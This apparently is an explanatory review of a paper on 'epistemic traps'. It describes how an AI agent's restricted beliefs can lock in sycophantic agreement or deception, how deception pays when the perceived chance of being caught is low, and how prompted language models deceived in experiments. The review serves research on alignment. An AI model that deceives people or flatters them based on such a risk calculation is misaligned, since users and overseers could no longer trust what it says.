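In *Epistemic Traps*, Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026) change the agent's beliefs instead of its reward. They borrow a model from economics in which an agent does what seems best given its beliefs, but can only hold beliefs from a limited set. It learns whichever belief in that set best fits the results of its own actions. Bad behaviour can then persist because it produces the evidence that seems to justify it.

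Suppose a chatbot can agree with a user's mistake or correct it. Users approve of agreement 60% of the time and of correction 80% of the time, but the chatbot assumes that the two rates add up to 100%. If it starts by agreeing, it sees 60% approval, infers that correction would get 40%, and keeps agreeing. If it starts by correcting, it sees 80% approval, infers that agreement would get 20%, and keeps correcting. Rewarding correction more than agreement is therefore not enough to ensure that the chatbot corrects users. Correction is the only lasting outcome if it earns approval more than half the time and agreement earns approval less than half the time.

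Their model of deception uses the risk of getting caught. Deceiving people is worth 100 if it succeeds and −100 if it fails, while honesty is always worth 10. Deception pays if the agent thinks the chance of getting caught is below

(100 − 10) / (100 − (−100)) = 0.45

Xu and colleagues propose building agents that cannot hold the optimistic beliefs that would justify deception. An agent that cannot believe its risk of being caught is below 90% will never start deceiving people, whereas one that cannot believe the risk is above 10% will continue even if they catch it every time.

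They tested both models on language models from six families, including GPT-5 Nano and DeepSeek-V3.2. Each language model made 50 choices in a row and saw the results of its last ten. In the first experiment, the language models became reliably honest only where the theory predicted, and switched back and forth most when both actions usually failed. These results fit the theory, but they would also fit a much simpler habit of repeating whatever was just rewarded and switching after a failure.

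The deception experiment gives little support to the paper's claim of "a deterministic pathway to alignment", because the models may simply have followed instructions. Models with optimistic beliefs deceived nearly every time, even when they were always caught, and models with pessimistic beliefs almost never did. The researchers set these beliefs only through the prompt. They told the optimistic model that it was a hacker, that the risk was below 10%, and that it should rarely change its mind. They told the pessimistic one that it was a cautious researcher, that the risk was above 90%, and that safety was its highest priority.

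The guarantee also depends on the payoffs. If successful deception were worth 1,900 instead of 100, the threshold would rise from 0.45 to 0.945, and an agent that believed the risk was 90% would then deceive. Designers would have to know the largest gain that deception could bring. Where the real risk is low, the design also requires the agent to overestimate it, which could make the agent worse at legitimate tasks that involve the same judgement. Bengio's predictor, by contrast, is designed to make its probabilities as accurate as the data allow.

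Xu and colleagues suggest, but do not test, several ways to build such limits into a model without a prompt. Developers could add a separate risk-assessment module that cannot output a probability below a set floor, include more examples of failure and caution in the pretraining text, or disable the circuits that represent a low risk of detection. Disabling circuits would run into the coverage problem, since other parts of the network might represent the same belief.
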